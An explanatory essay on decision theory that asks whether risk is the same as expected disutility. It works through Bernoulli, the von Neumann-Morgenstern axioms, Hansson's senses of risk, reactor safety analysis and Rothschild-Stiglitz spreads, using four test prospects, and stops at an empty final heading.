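# Is risk the same thing as expected utility?

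## What expected utility is, and what people mean by risk

Risk and expected utility both describe choices with uncertain outcomes. Expected utility is the central quantity of decision theory, the study of how agents' choices should fit their beliefs and values. Risk is a looser term that engineers, economists, insurers and philosophers use in several ways, most of which refer to how probable an outcome is, how bad it would be, or both. Expected utility also combines the probabilities of outcomes with how good or bad they are, and some analysts conclude that the two are the same quantity.

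The answer matters because two options can have the same expected utility and still look very different. For example, paying 10 for certain and taking a 1% chance of losing 1,000 have the same expected utility for anyone who values each unit of money equally. If risk is expected utility with the sign reversed, the two options are equally risky, and a person who calls the 1% chance far riskier is either mistaken or talking about something else. If risk is a different quantity, an agency that ranks hazards by expected harm alone is not accounting for risk.

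### From expected value to expected utility

A prospect is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Economists also call it a "gamble" or "lottery", whether it involves surgery, a pension plan or roulette. The expected value of a prospect is the sum of its amounts of money, each multiplied by its probability. An even chance of 0 or 100 has an expected value of 50.

Expected value was the accepted way to price a gamble until the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli argued against it in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954; Latin original 1738). Suppose a very poor man has a ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing with equal probability, so its expected value is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought the man would not be foolish to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. Both men face the same amounts and probabilities,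 so the difference must lie in what the money is worth to each of them.

That worth is utility: a number for how good an outcome is to an agent. Expected utility is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. For a prospect with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ).

Bernoulli also hypothesized that a small gain brings utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns, which makes u the logarithm of wealth. He then applied the rule to marine insurance. A merchant, Caius, has goods in Amsterdam that will sell for 10,000 rubles if they reach Petersburg. At that time of year five ships in a hundred sink, so his expected loss is 500 rubles, but the cheapest insurance costs 800. Under the logarithmic rule, Caius should insure the goods if the rest of his fortune is below about 5,043 rubles and ship them uninsured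 if it is above that. By the same rule, whoever sells him the policy needs a fortune of at least 14,243 rubles for the sale to be worthwhile.

Decision theorists now mostly treat utility as a measure of preference, without tying it to pleasure or any other single good. Ranking the outcomes is not enough to calculate expected utility, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows. Someone going for a walk thinks the probability of rain is 0.6. They would most like to stay dry without carrying an umbrella, and would rather carry one than get wet. If these three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, at 5 against 4. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home is now better, at 4.4 against 4. The distances between outcomes must therefore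 mean something, or the advice depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

We can use gambles to measure how far apart options are on a utility scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer the traveller a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until the lottery seems exactly as good to them as a sure trip to Bangkok. If the chance of Cardiff is then three quarters, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. If we set them at 1 and 5, Bangkok gets 4. Both scales represent the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures.

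Preferences therefore determine utility only up to the choice of zero and unit. An outcome has no absolute utility, and the numbers alone don't allow us to compare one person's utilities with another's. Every permissible scale ranks prospects the same way, but if we use expected utility to measure risk, a statement such as "this prospect has an expected disutility of 10" has no meaning until we choose a zero and a unit.

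### The theorem behind the rule

The traveller's scale takes for granted that people value a lottery by averaging the utilities of its prizes. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive this from conditions on preference. A standard modern statement has four axioms:

- **Completeness.** For any two prospects, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good.
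- **Transitivity.** If B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** A preference between two prospects survives when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third.

The traveller, who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, can illustrate independence. Suppose she must pick one of those cities before a coin is tossed. If it lands heads, she goes to the city she picked, and if it lands tails, she goes to Amsterdam whatever she picked. Independence requires her still to pick Cardiff. Her choice makes no difference on tails, so Amsterdam should not influence it.

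The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent who violates it will pay to end up back where they started, trading A for B, B for C, and then C plus a small fee for A. Continuity looks less secure. Many people say they would refuse any gamble between death and winning $10, however small the chance of death. But the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which exposes them to a very small chance of a fatal accident. Independence has drawn the most criticism of the four axioms.

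The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function, unique except for its zero and unit, on which the agent always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* lists as a separate axiom the assumption that only the final probabilities of the prizes matter, however they arise. So a prize of £5,000 for three heads in a row is worth the same as £5,000 for drawing the one yellow ball out of eight. Some critics object that this leaves no room for enjoying or hating the gamble itself.

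This result means that someone with orderly preferences chooses as if they were multiplying utilities by probabilities, though they need not actually do the calculation. The utilities are a numerical description of those preferences. Because they are derived from choices among gambles, they already reflect whatever makes a person cautious about gambles. Machina (2008), in *Expected Utility Hypothesis*, still called expected utility the leading model of economic choice under uncertainty, while acknowledging evidence that people may depart from it systematically.

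### How a curved utility function produces caution

Suppose an agent's utility for an amount of money is the square root of that amount, and consider the same even chance of 0 or 100. The utility of 0 is 0 and the utility of 100 is 10, so the gamble's expected utility is 5. A sure 25 also has a utility of 5, so the agent values it the same as the gamble, even though the gamble pays 50 on average.

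A prospect's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that an agent finds exactly as good as the prospect. Here it is less than the expected value because the square-root function is concave, meaning that each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before. An amount of 25 already gives half the utility of 100. With a straight-line utility function, the certainty equivalent would be 50. With a convex one, such as the square of the amount, it would be about 71, so the agent would choose the gamble over a sure 60.

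The same reasoning can be used in reverse, to infer the shape of a person's utility curve from the price they put on a gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of someone who values a 50% chance of €100 at €30. If the utility of nothing is set at zero, expected utility theory implies that €30 has half the utility of €100 for this person.

An agent's risk attitude is how much average gain it will give up to avoid or to get uncertainty. The square-root agent will give up as much as 25, so it is risk-averse about money. The same agent is risk-neutral about utility, since it considers a sure outcome with a utility of 5 and any gamble with an expected utility of 5 equally good. Stefánsson points out that the formula builds this neutrality in. The encyclopedia's entry on risk also describes a person who would accept 3 units of utility for sure in place of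 an even chance of 10 units or nothing. Nobody can fit that description on von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale, because the scale would assign the sure thing a utility of 5. Whether such a person is conceivable on some other understanding of utility is one of the main disagreements between defenders and critics of expected utility.

### Five senses of "risk"

"Risk" has no comparable standard definition. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, lists five common technical senses and illustrates them with smoking:

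1. An unwanted event that may or may not occur. Lung cancer is a risk that smokers face.
2. The cause of such an event. Smoking is a health risk.
3. The probability of such an event. The risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life is put as high as 50%.
4. The statistical expectation of such events, meaning probability multiplied by severity. The total risk from smoking exceeds that from any other cause that risk analysts have examined.
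5. The fact that someone decides with known probabilities. A decision whether to smoke is a "decision under risk", because the probabilities of the various diseases are so well known.

Hansson calls the fourth sense the standard one in professional risk analysis. According to the encyclopedia's entry, an influential 1975 study of reactor safety introduced it to the field, and some analysts now accept no other. It is also the closest of the five to expected utility, but not identical to it. Risk analysts commonly measure severity in deaths, and the expected number of deaths equals expected disutility only if the thousandth death is as bad as the first. They also count only unwanted events, whereas expected utility includes good outcomes too.

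Risk analysts don't all use the word the same way either. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Paté-Cornell (2025) allows that risk may simply be the probability that a system fails within a given time, or may require the whole probability distribution of outcomes to describe. Outside the technical fields, people mostly use "risk" more vaguely, for a situation in which something bad might or might not happen. The encyclopedia's entry cites linguistic evidence that the technical definitions have had almost no effect on this everyday use.

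### Measure, attitude and decision rule

Some of the disagreement about risk comes from people answering different questions. Caius and his cargo can keep three of them apart.

Saying how much risk the voyage contains requires a risk measure, a rule that gives each prospect a number for how risky it is. Caius's risk attitude is how he feels about bearing that risk. To decide whether to insure, he needs a decision rule, which ranks his options and normally takes account of the premium and the profit as well as the danger.

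Economists often deliberately distinguish how risky a gamble is from how risk-averse a person is. In *An Economic Index of Riskiness*, Aumann and Serrano (2008) assign a number to each gamble and require, roughly, that less risk-averse people accept riskier gambles. This requirement makes sense only if riskiness and risk aversion are different.

Expected utility entered the theory as part of a decision rule: choose the option with the highest expected utility. People who claim that risk is expected disutility use this quantity to measure risk, which makes risk relative to the person. Suppose a rich Caius and a poor Caius send identical cargoes on the same ship, and each has a 5% chance of losing 10,000 rubles. Any measure based only on amounts and probabilities is the same for both men, but their expected utilities differ because the loss would ruin one and merely annoy the other. This example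 favours the claim if the poor man runs the greater risk, but counts against it if both run the same risk and the rich man can simply better afford the loss.

### Four test prospects

Four simple prospects bring out where the rival views of risk part company. Each has an expected loss of 10.

| Prospect | Outcomes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | A sure loss of 10 | 1 × 10 = 10 |
| B | A 10% chance of losing 100, otherwise nothing | 0.10 × 100 = 10 |
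| C | A 1% chance of losing 1,000, otherwise nothing | 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 |
| D | An even chance of losing 100 or gaining 80 | 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 10 |

A involves no uncertainty, and many people would hesitate to call it a risk. One of B and C is ten times as probable as the other but a tenth as severe. Only D includes a possible gain, and its total depends on counting that gain. An analyst who followed Hansson's fourth sense literally and added up only the unwanted outcomes would put D at 50, five times as high as the others.

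If the figures are amounts of money, the four prospects have the same expected utility only for an agent whose utility function is a straight line from a loss of 1,000 to a gain of 80. If the function is concave, their expected utilities differ. If the figures are units of utility, all four prospects have an expected disutility of 10 for every agent, so anyone who equates risk with expected disutility must call them equally risky.

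## The case that risk is expected disutility

As a formula, the claim that risk is expected utility with its sign reversed is

risk = −EU = p₁·d(x₁) + p₂·d(x₂) + … + pₙ·d(xₙ),

where d(x) is the disutility of an outcome, equal to −u(x). People have multiplied harms by their probabilities for three centuries. Most of them measured the harm in money or lives instead of utility, though, and not all of them called the result "risk".

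### From gamblers' stakes to expected harm

In *The Doctrine of Chances*, the mathematician Abraham de Moivre called the risk of losing a sum "the reverse of Expectation" and measured it by multiplying the sum by the probability of losing it. This wording comes from the third English edition of 1756, but he had presented an early Latin version of the work to the Royal Society in 1711.

In one of de Moivre's examples, a player stakes £5 against an opponent's £3, with four chances in six of winning. The player's expectation from the opponent's stake is 3 × 4/6, or £2. The risk on the player's own stake is 5 × 2/6, or about £1.67. Subtracting the risk from the expectation leaves an advantage of about 33 pence. So de Moivre's risk covers only the possible loss, and the possible gain is counted separately. He also thought of the risk as the fair price for securing a stake against loss. By this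 standard the risk on Caius's cargo is 500 rubles, and an insurer who asks 800 is charging more than the risk.

Bernoulli replaced money with utility, but his "value of the risk" is a gamble's certainty equivalent, not a measure of danger. The translator notes that "risks" here means gambles. Bernoulli comes closer to the modern sense of risk when he argues that a fair game harms both players. Suppose two people with 100 ducats each bet 50 on an even chance. Each is equally likely to end with 50 or 150, which under the logarithmic rule is worth √(50 × 150), or just under 87 ducats, so each has lost more than 13 ducats by agreeing to play. A player who starts with 200 ducats and makes the same bet loses only about 6. De Moivre's method gives both players a risk of 25 and an expectation of 25, with no disadvantage to either.

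The definition that fits the equation best comes from statistics. In the 1930s and 1940s Abraham Wald treated statistical inference as a kind of decision, in which someone uses data to choose an action without knowing the true state of the world. A loss function L gives the cost of each action in each state. The risk of a decision rule δ when the true state is θ is then the expected loss from following the rule:

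R(θ, δ) = E[L(θ, δ(X))],

where X is the data. For example, suppose a researcher wants to decide whether the mean of some quantity is zero, and counts a correct decision as a loss of 0 and a wrong one as a loss of 1. The risk of a rule is then the probability that it leads to the wrong decision. If one mistake is worse than the other, the researcher can give it a larger loss. A researcher with prior probabilities for the possible states can also average the risk over them to get a single number.

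If the losses are disutilities, Wald's risk is expected disutility by definition, so his choice of word is weak evidence of what an insurer or a safety engineer is trying to measure.

Engineers adopted the concept of expected harm through work on nuclear power. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probabilities and consequences of a major reactor accident. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, he proposed to calculate the probabilities of very many chains of component failures and combine them into an overall accident risk. The result was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400.

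Its executive summary explains that risk involves both the likelihood and the consequences of an event. A person's yearly chance of injury in a car accident was about one in 130, and of death about one in 4,000. Across society, this came to 1.5 million injuries and about 55,000 deaths a year. Someone living near a reactor had one chance in 5 billion of dying in a reactor accident in any given year. Rasmussen's team used such figures to compare reactors with cars, falls and lightning. But the team reported deaths, illnesses and property damage separately, and did not judge whether the nuclear risk was acceptable. These figures are expectations of particular harms, which nobody had yet converted into utility.

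*Determining overall risk* (Campbell, 2005) defends a general version of the idea, on which risk is expected harm. It distinguishes an action's risk with respect to one possible outcome from its overall risk, which is the sum of the risks of all the harms it could cause. *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (Willis, Morral et al., 2005) recommends that the US Department of Homeland Security consistently define terrorism risk in terms of expected annual consequences. *Guiding Resource Allocations Based on Terrorism Risk* (Willis, 2007) applies this approach to a federal programme that funds security and emergency preparedness in large cities. It multiplies the probability of an attack (threat), the probability that an attack succeeds (vulnerability) and the damage if it does (consequence) to give an expected loss.

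### The argument and its appeal

The simplest argument for the equation has two premises and a conclusion:

1. How risky a prospect is depends only on how probable its outcomes are and how bad they are.
2. Expected disutility depends only on how probable the outcomes are and how bad they are.
3. Therefore, the risk of a prospect is its expected disutility.

Much of the argument's appeal is that the resulting measure would be useful. One use is to put unlike harms on the same scale. We can't tell from the driving figures in the *Reactor Safety Study* alone whether injuries or deaths make up more of the risk of driving. If, for illustration, a death is 100 times as bad as an injury, then the yearly chance of injury contributes 1/130, or about 0.008, and the chance of death contributes 100/4,000, or 0.025, so deaths make up about three quarters of the total. People will dispute the factor of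 100, and Willis and colleagues accordingly wanted risk estimates that account for differences in citizens' values. But anyone who has to choose between preventing injuries and preventing deaths uses some such factor, even if only implicitly.

An engineer can also estimate the expected harm from each failure separately and then add the estimates. Probabilities of failure cannot be added this way, because two hazards with a 60% chance each would make a 120% chance.

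The addition requires some care, as de Moivre showed with gains. In his example, someone will receive £90 if one event happens, with probability 3/5, and another £90 if a second, independent event happens, with probability 4/9. The expectations are £54 and £40, for a total of £94. But if the person can collect only once, the second event matters only when the first doesn't happen, so it adds 2/5 of £40, or £16, and the total is £70. The same correction applies to a harm that can happen only once, such as death. Campbell similarly says that risks can be summed over time as long as the probabilities obey probability theory.

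A third reason to equate risk with expected disutility is that doing so connects risk to choice. An agent who satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms always prefers the prospect with the lower expected disutility. If that quantity is risk, an agent who knows which option is riskier also knows which one to reject. By contrast, an investor who measures risk by the standard deviation of returns still has to decide how much return to give up for a smaller deviation.

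### Shared ingredients do not make one quantity

These are good reasons to calculate expected disutility, but the argument as it stands is invalid. The area and perimeter of a rectangle both depend only on its length and width, yet they are different quantities. A 1-by-9 rectangle and a 3-by-3 square have the same area, but their perimeters are 20 and 12.

Many other quantities depend only on the probabilities and utilities of the outcomes. Here are three for the four test prospects, with the figures read as units of utility. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

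| Prospect | Expected disutility | Variance | Worst loss | Probability of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sure loss of 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| B: 10% chance of losing 100 | 10 | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| C: 1% chance of losing 1,000 | 10 | 9,900 | 1,000 | 1% |
| D: even chance of losing 100 or gaining 80 | 10 | 8,100 | 100 | 50% |

Variance and worst loss both rank C as the riskiest and A as the least risky, while probability of a loss reverses their positions. Someone who accepts that risk depends only on probability and badness could adopt any of these measures. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the correct way to combine the two is to multiply each outcome's probability by its badness and add the results.

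### Adding the independence axiom

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem looks like the obvious source for that premise, since it derives the multiplying and adding from conditions on a ranking. A defender of the equation can apply the same conditions to a ranking of prospects by risk:

1. The relation "at least as risky as" is complete, transitive and continuous.
2. It satisfies independence: if one prospect is riskier than another, it remains riskier when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third.
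3. The numbers that the theorem then assigns to outcomes are their disutilities.
4. Therefore, one prospect is riskier than another exactly when its expected disutility is higher.

This argument is valid, and it rules out some of the rivals. Worst loss, for example, violates independence. A sure loss of 10 has a larger worst loss than a sure loss of 5, but if we mix each with the same chance of losing 1,000, their worst losses become equal.

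Yet the axioms alone don't establish that risk is expected disutility. Ranking prospects by their probability of a loss also satisfies all of them. That probability is the expected value of a function that assigns 1 to every loss, however large, and 0 to everything else. Only the third premise excludes this ranking, and that premise needs a reason to think that the badness of outcomes sets the scale of risk.

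Independence is also much harder to accept for risk than for preference. Many people would say that losing 10 for certain and keeping your money for certain both involve no risk, because neither is uncertain. Suppose a coin toss gives you one of these sure things on heads and lets you keep your money on tails. If the sure thing is the loss, you have an even chance of losing 10, but if it is keeping your money, you keep it whatever the coin does. If the two sure things are equally risky, independence requires these two mixtures to be equally risky too, which is absurd.

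If all sure outcomes carried the same risk, independence would make every prospect equally risky. So a person must either reject independence as a rule about risk or accept that a sure loss is riskier than no loss. Anyone who equates risk with expected disutility has to say that certainty does not remove risk. Those who find that obviously false will not accept the second premise.

The reason for accepting independence about preference doesn't apply to riskiness. The traveller choosing between Cardiff and Bangkok can ignore what happens on tails, because her choice makes no difference to it. But when we ask how risky a whole prospect is, the tails branch is part of what we are assessing.

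A defender might reply that "riskier" should mean "what a rational agent has more reason to avoid". The theorem would then apply directly, but only because the definition makes risk the opposite of preference. Strangely, the definition would also make some certain outcomes riskier than gambles. For example, 1 unit of utility for certain has an expected disutility of −1, while an even chance of 1,000 units or nothing has an expected disutility of −500. An agent who follows the theorem prefers the gamble, so the certain unit would count as riskier.

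The theorem thus yields an ordering of preference. Its defenders can recommend using that ordering wherever we now talk of risk, and this may be good advice for someone setting priorities among hazards, but they have not derived that recommendation from the meaning of the word "risk".

### The equation can rank large losses higher

Critics sometimes object that expected disutility must treat a small certain loss and a rare disaster alike. That is true of expected loss in money, but not of the equation. Suppose the figures in the test prospects are amounts of money, and that disutility is the square of the loss. The expected disutilities of A, B and C are then

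- A: 10² = 100
- B: 0.10 × 100² = 1,000
- C: 0.01 × 1,000² = 10,000.

Now C is ten times as high as B, and B is ten times as high as A. An agency that considers one accident that kills a thousand people worse than a thousand accidents that kill one person each can use a similar curve for lives.

The drawback of this flexibility is that, with a curved function, the expected disutilities of separate hazards can't simply be added. Two independent hazards, each identical to B, have an expected disutility of 1,000 each when assessed separately, or 2,000 in total. Assessed together, they give an 18% chance of losing 100 and a 1% chance of losing 200, for an expected disutility of 1,800 + 400 = 2,200. If a single storm would instead trigger both, there is a 10% chance of losing 200, and the expected disutility is 4,000. The expected loss in money is 20 in every case. A defender can reasonably say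 that the higher figure is correct because two losses in one storm are worse than two separate ones, but then an engineer can't assess each hazard alone and add the results. Adding still works for mutually exclusive outcomes, provided that each describes the whole loss.

The blog post *Certain death*, which summarises a 2009 paper by the risk researcher Terje Aven, raises the objection that any choice of disutility function is somewhat arbitrary, and that a decision-maker may not want to apply the same function to every kind of event. Measuring preferences answers this for an individual whose preferences are settled, as with the traveller's preferences over cities, but a public agency has no single set of preferences to measure.

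Squaring the losses breaks the tie only if the original figures are amounts of money. If they are units of utility, they already include whatever makes large losses especially bad, so the tie remains. Someone who still thinks C is the riskiest must believe that risk depends on more than expected disutility.

### The sign, the zero and the unit

Expected utility goes up as prospects get better, and risk goes up as they get worse, so risk cannot be expected utility itself. Reversing the sign to get expected disutility solves this, and is no more troubling than Wald's decision to count losses instead of gains. Some risks will then be negative. If doing nothing has a disutility of zero, a free lottery ticket with an even chance of winning 100 units of utility has a risk of −50. A negative risk sounds odd, but we could take it, like a negative debt, to mean that the prospect is worth having.

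The zero and the unit of the disutility scale cause more trouble because they are arbitrary. Suppose one prospect has an expected disutility of 5 and another of 10. We can't conclude that the second is twice as risky, because we could add 90 to the disutility of every outcome without changing anything about the agent or the prospects. The expected disutilities would then be 95 and 100, making the second only about 5% higher. Such a change of scale preserves the ranking of prospects and comparisons between differences, such as the statement that one safety measure reduces risk by twice as much as another, but it does not preserve ratios of risk.

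The natural reply is to agree on a baseline, with zero disutility for the outcome in which nothing goes wrong. Only the unit is then left to choose, and changing it doesn't affect ratios. In the test prospects, "otherwise nothing" is already assumed to have zero disutility.

For many decisions, however, several baselines are reasonable. Suppose a patient has a disease with a 20% chance of death if untreated, 10% with a drug and 5% with surgery. Let death have a disutility of 100, and ignore everything else. Measured from survival, the options score 5 for surgery, 10 for the drug and 20 for no treatment, so the drug is twice as risky as surgery. Measured from no treatment, surgery scores −15 and the drug −10. The patient should choose surgery either way, but the claim that the drug is twice as risky depends on measuring from survival.

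Counts of deaths avoid this problem because they have a natural zero, which may be one reason safety analysts prefer them. Bernoulli's conversion back into money also avoids it. By accepting the fair bet, the player with 100 ducats loses about 13 ducats and the player with 200 loses about 6, and we can compare these losses without comparing one person's utilities with another's.

However, the conversion changes the ratios. If disutility is the square of the loss, the expected disutilities of A, B and C are 100, 1,000 and 10,000, but the sure losses that the agent finds equally bad are their square roots, which are 10, about 32 and 100. C is a hundred times as risky as A on the first scale and ten times as risky on the second. Both scales give the same ranking, so an agent who only wants to choose among these prospects can use either, but anyone who wants to say how much risk there is has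 to choose one scale and defend that choice.

### Losses that are certain

Prospect A is certain, so it is not a risk in the everyday sense that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, in which the bad event might not happen. *Certain death* likewise calls certain death "not risky" and uncertain death "risky" in its full title. On definitions that make uncertainty part of risk, A is a loss that involves no risk.

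A defender of the equation can answer by raising the probability of a loss. A 90% chance of losing 10 has an expected disutility of 9, a 99% chance has 9.9, and a certain loss has 10. If certainty removes risk, then risk must either drop from near its highest value to zero when the loss becomes certain, or start falling before that. Variance starts falling earlier, from 25 when the probability of the loss is 50% to 9 at 90% and about 1 at 99%. If variance measured risk, a faulty valve that was already likely to fail would become less risky as failure became more likely.

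This reply is convincing about what safety engineers ought to minimise, but less so about what "risk" means. We can say without contradiction that the valve's failure went from a risk to a certainty, and that this made matters worse. That makes sense only if getting riskier and getting worse are different things.

One could also restrict the equation to prospects with some uncertainty and classify certain losses separately. A 99.9% chance of losing 10 would then have a risk of 9.99, while a certain loss of 10 would have no risk. This wouldn't affect choices among options, provided that the agent counted certain losses and risks together. But anyone who adopts this restriction concedes that risk, unlike expected disutility, requires uncertainty.

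### Possible gains

Prospect D creates a different problem, since it scores 50 if we count only its possible loss and 10 if we also count its possible gain. De Moivre would have reported a risk of 50, an expectation of 40 and a disadvantage of 10.

Campbell's rule for risk–benefit analysis subtracts any good features of an outcome that is harmful on balance from its level of harm, instead of counting them as separate benefits. If a crash destroys a car worth 100 and the owner collects 30 from an insurer, the harm is 70. In D, however, the gain of 80 belongs to a different outcome from the loss, and that outcome isn't harmful. A risk–benefit analysis would therefore enter 50 as the risk and 40 as the benefit.

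The equation in its original form gives D a risk of 10, because expected utility includes every outcome. The consequences are hard to accept. If we raise the possible gain from 80 to 100, D's risk drops to zero, although the chance of losing 100 is unchanged. If we raise it to 120, the risk is −10. By the same reasoning, a large enough prize would make Russian roulette risk-free for anyone whose utility function has no upper limit. Most people would say the prize makes the risk worth taking, which implies that the risk is still there.

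Counting only the harm as risk fits ordinary speech and the practice of risk analysts better. But expected harm is only one part of expected utility with the sign reversed, and an agent who minimised that part alone would turn down every gamble with a possible loss, however good the odds. To choose well, the agent must go by the expected harm minus the expected benefit. Anyone who equates risk with expected disutility must therefore give up either the ordinary distinction between a risk and the reward for taking it, or the direct connection between risk and rational choice.

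Counting only harms also makes the baseline more important. When gains and losses both count, moving the zero changes the scores but never the ranking. If we drop the gains, the zero determines which outcomes are harms. Measured from no loss, A, B and C have expected harms of 10 each, and D has 50. Suppose we measure instead from a loss of 10, which is the average result of each prospect. A now involves no harm, because its result equals the baseline. B has a 10% chance of falling 90 short, which gives 9. C has a 1% chance of falling 990 short, which gives 9.9, and D has an even chance of falling 90 short, which gives 45. A, B and C are no longer tied, and the sure loss no longer carries any risk, because the numbers now measure how far the bad outcomes lie below the average.

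## Risk as spread around the average

Economists and investors usually treat risk as a property of a prospect's probability distribution. The more widely the outcomes spread around their average, the riskier the prospect. On this view, expected utility is the value an agent puts on the whole prospect, and risk is one of the things that affect that value.

We can separate the two with the certainty equivalent. Economists call the difference between it and the expected value the risk premium:

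risk premium = expected value − certainty equivalent.

For the square-root agent offered an even chance of 0 or 100, the premium is 50 − 25 = 25, which is how much of the average payoff this agent would give up to avoid the spread. Someone with a straighter utility curve would give up less to avoid the same spread. On this view, the rich Caius and the poor Caius run the same risk when they ship identical cargoes, though the poor man minds it more.

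Friedman, Isaac and colleagues (2014) point out in *Risky Curves* that economists adopted this technical meaning only in the second half of the twentieth century. In medicine, engineering and insurance, as in the dictionary, risk means the possibility of harm. People are automatically averse to risk in that sense, because an outcome that someone prefers is not a loss to them. But a person may dislike spread, ignore it or seek it out.

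### Variance and diversification

Variance entered finance through an objection to maximising expected return. In *Portfolio Selection*, Markowitz (1952) rejected that rule because sensible investors diversify, but the rule never makes a diversified portfolio better than every undiversified one. A portfolio's expected return is the weighted average of its securities' expected returns, so an investor can always maximise it by putting everything into the security with the highest expected return.

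Markowitz proposed that investors want a high expected return and a low variance. A portfolio is efficient if no other has a lower variance with at least the same expected return, or a higher expected return with no more variance. His rule limits the choice to efficient portfolios, and the investor picks one of them.

Diversification lowers variance because good and bad results partly cancel, but only if the securities don't all move together. Suppose every share has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 20%. A portfolio split equally between two shares with uncorrelated returns has a standard deviation of 14.1%. Markowitz's example of poor diversification was a portfolio of sixty railway securities, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. If each pair of railway shares has a correlation of 0.5, a portfolio split equally among all sixty has a standard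 deviation of 14.3%, slightly higher than that of the two-share portfolio. Adding more railway shares would never bring it below 14.1%. Markowitz (1976), in *Markowitz Revisited*, calls this limit the "law of the average covariance".

Markowitz observed that financial writing could usually replace "risk" with "variance of return" with little change in apparent meaning. The four test prospects have the same expected loss, but their standard deviations are 0 for A, 30 for B, 99.5 for C and 90 for D. An agent with a linear utility function doesn't mind risk, so it finds all four equally bad but can still agree that C is riskier than A. Equating risk with expected utility rules out that judgment. Measuring risk by spread also gives the sure loss, A, the score that everyday speech suggests, though it has the drawback already seen with the faulty valve.

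### What every risk-averse person dislikes

Variance is only one way to put a number on spread. The economists Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, looked for a more general definition. They compared four accounts of what makes a prospect Y riskier than a prospect X with the same average:

- **Noise.** Y is X with a further gamble added to its outcomes, where the added gamble averages zero whatever the outcome of X.
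- **Unanimous dislike.** No risk-averse expected-utility maximiser prefers Y to X.
- **Heavier tails.** Y results from X by one or more mean-preserving spreads, which move probability from the middle of the distribution to its ends and leave the average unchanged.
- **Variance.** Y has the greater variance.

Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that Y is X plus noise exactly when no risk-averse agent prefers Y to X, and exactly when Y has heavier tails than X. These three definitions of "riskier" therefore always give the same ranking, while variance gives a different one. The easier part of the proof is that noise never raises expected utility. A risk-averse agent has a concave utility function, so losing a fair gamble lowers utility more than winning it raises utility. The harder part is to show that if X has at least as much expected utility as Y under every concave utility function, then adding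 some noise to X produces Y. Rasmusen and Petrakis (1992) found a mistake in the original proof and corrected it with a simpler kind of spread, which changes the probabilities of three outcomes instead of four. Abe (2024), in *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk*, shows how to construct the sequence of spreads directly for simple lotteries.

We can build three of the test prospects by adding noise to A:

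- **From A to B.** Replace the sure loss of 10 with a 10% chance of losing 100 and a 90% chance of losing nothing.
- **From B to C.** Replace B's loss of 100 with a 10% chance of losing 1,000. The overall chance of that loss is 10% of 10%, or 1%.
- **From B to D.** Keep B's loss of 100, but replace its "otherwise nothing" with a fair gamble that loses 100 with probability 4/9 and gains 80 with probability 5/9. The chance of losing 100 rises to 10% + 90% × 4/9, or 50%.

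None of these steps changes the average, so B, C and D are all riskier than A, and C and D are both riskier than B.

Adding a fair gamble can't turn C into D or D into C. C can lose 1,000, and with a fair gamble added it could still lose at least that much, whereas D never loses more than 100. D can gain 80, and with a fair gamble added it could still gain at least that much, whereas C never gains anything.

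Rothschild and Stiglitz's general test compares areas under the two distributions. An equivalent test is to choose a level and calculate each prospect's average shortfall below it, counting outcomes at or above the level as zero. Y is riskier than X if the two have the same mean and Y's average shortfall is at least as high as X's at every level. At a level of −100, C's average shortfall is 1% of 900, or 9, and D's is 0. At a level of zero, C's is 10 and D's is 50. C's is higher at the first level and D's at the second, so the test ranks neither as riskier than the other.

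This means risk-averse people can disagree about C and D. Suppose Ann values each unit gained half as much as each unit lost. For her, C has an expected utility of −10 and D has −50 + 20 = −30, so she prefers C. Ben counts gains and losses equally, except that every unit lost beyond 100 is twice as bad. For him, C has an expected utility of −19 and D has −10, so he prefers D. Both are risk-averse because their utility functions are concave.

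Expected utility therefore gives only a partial order of risk among prospects with the same average. It ranks one prospect as riskier than another only when every risk-averse agent prefers the other, and a complete ranking needs a further principle, such as the one behind Aumann and Serrano's index. Someone who equates risk with expected utility can reply that Ann and Ben each have a complete ranking of their own. That would mean they disagree about which prospect is riskier, but it seems more natural to say that they disagree about which risk they would rather bear.

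Knowing which risk is greater doesn't determine how much of a risk to take. After a mean-preserving spread in a share's return, any fixed holding of the share is no better than before for a risk-averse investor. But the investor won't necessarily buy less of it, as HET Website's *Riskiness* shows in its account of portfolio choice. Concluding that the investor will buy less requires an extra assumption about how the curvature of utility changes with wealth.

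### The price of a small risk

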